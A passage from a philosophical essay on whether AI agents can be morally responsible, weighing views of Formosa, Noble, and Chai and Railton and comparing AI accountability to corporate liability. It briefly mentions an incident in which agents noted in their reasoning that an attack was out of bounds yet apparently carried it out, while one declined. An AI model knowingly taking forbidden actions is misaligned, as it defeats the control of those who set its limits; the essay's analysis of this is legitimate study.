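Noble and Noble argue that responsibility belongs only to biological agents, and that AI as people now conceive it poses no threat of responsible agency. Even if this is true, people may still need to guard against harm from AI. Formosa and colleagues give the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear is not to blame, because moral requirements do not apply to it, but the campers still have to protect their food.

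Formosa and colleagues describe a standard view on which a moral agent can deliberate rationally and freely and can recognise moral requirements, and both abilities depend on consciousness. They think future machines might have a limited moral agency without being conscious. The agents in July recorded in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, but a sentence in a transcript does not show that they already had some of this agency. A person who knowingly broke the rule would be more to blame, but blame also assumes that the person could have taken the rule seriously as a reason to stop, and the agents may have lacked that ability. The agent that declined is slightly better evidence of moral agency, because its conduct matched its judgement.

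Chai and Railton propose holding AI agents accountable the way we hold companies accountable. A company has no single mind and no moral emotions, but it can pursue goals and follow or violate rules, and a court can fine it or break it up. They add that such an agent must be susceptible to benefits and harms so that incentives can work on it.

That condition is hard for present agents to meet. A company has money and a continuing existence to lose, and the people who run it will change its conduct to protect them. With a language-model agent, it is not even clear whether we would penalise a single run, the weights that thousands of runs share, or the whole system of model, software and tools. Developers can retrain the weights, and this may well change what later agents do, but it is a repair, like fixing a faulty brake, rather than a penalty.

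It matters for responsibility that these agents have nothing of their own at stake. A dog's owner may have to pay for damage the dog did against his wishes, and nobody needs to settle what the dog intended. An agent loses nothing when its run is ended, so for now a penalty can only affect the people and companies who choose its tasks, tools and supervision.
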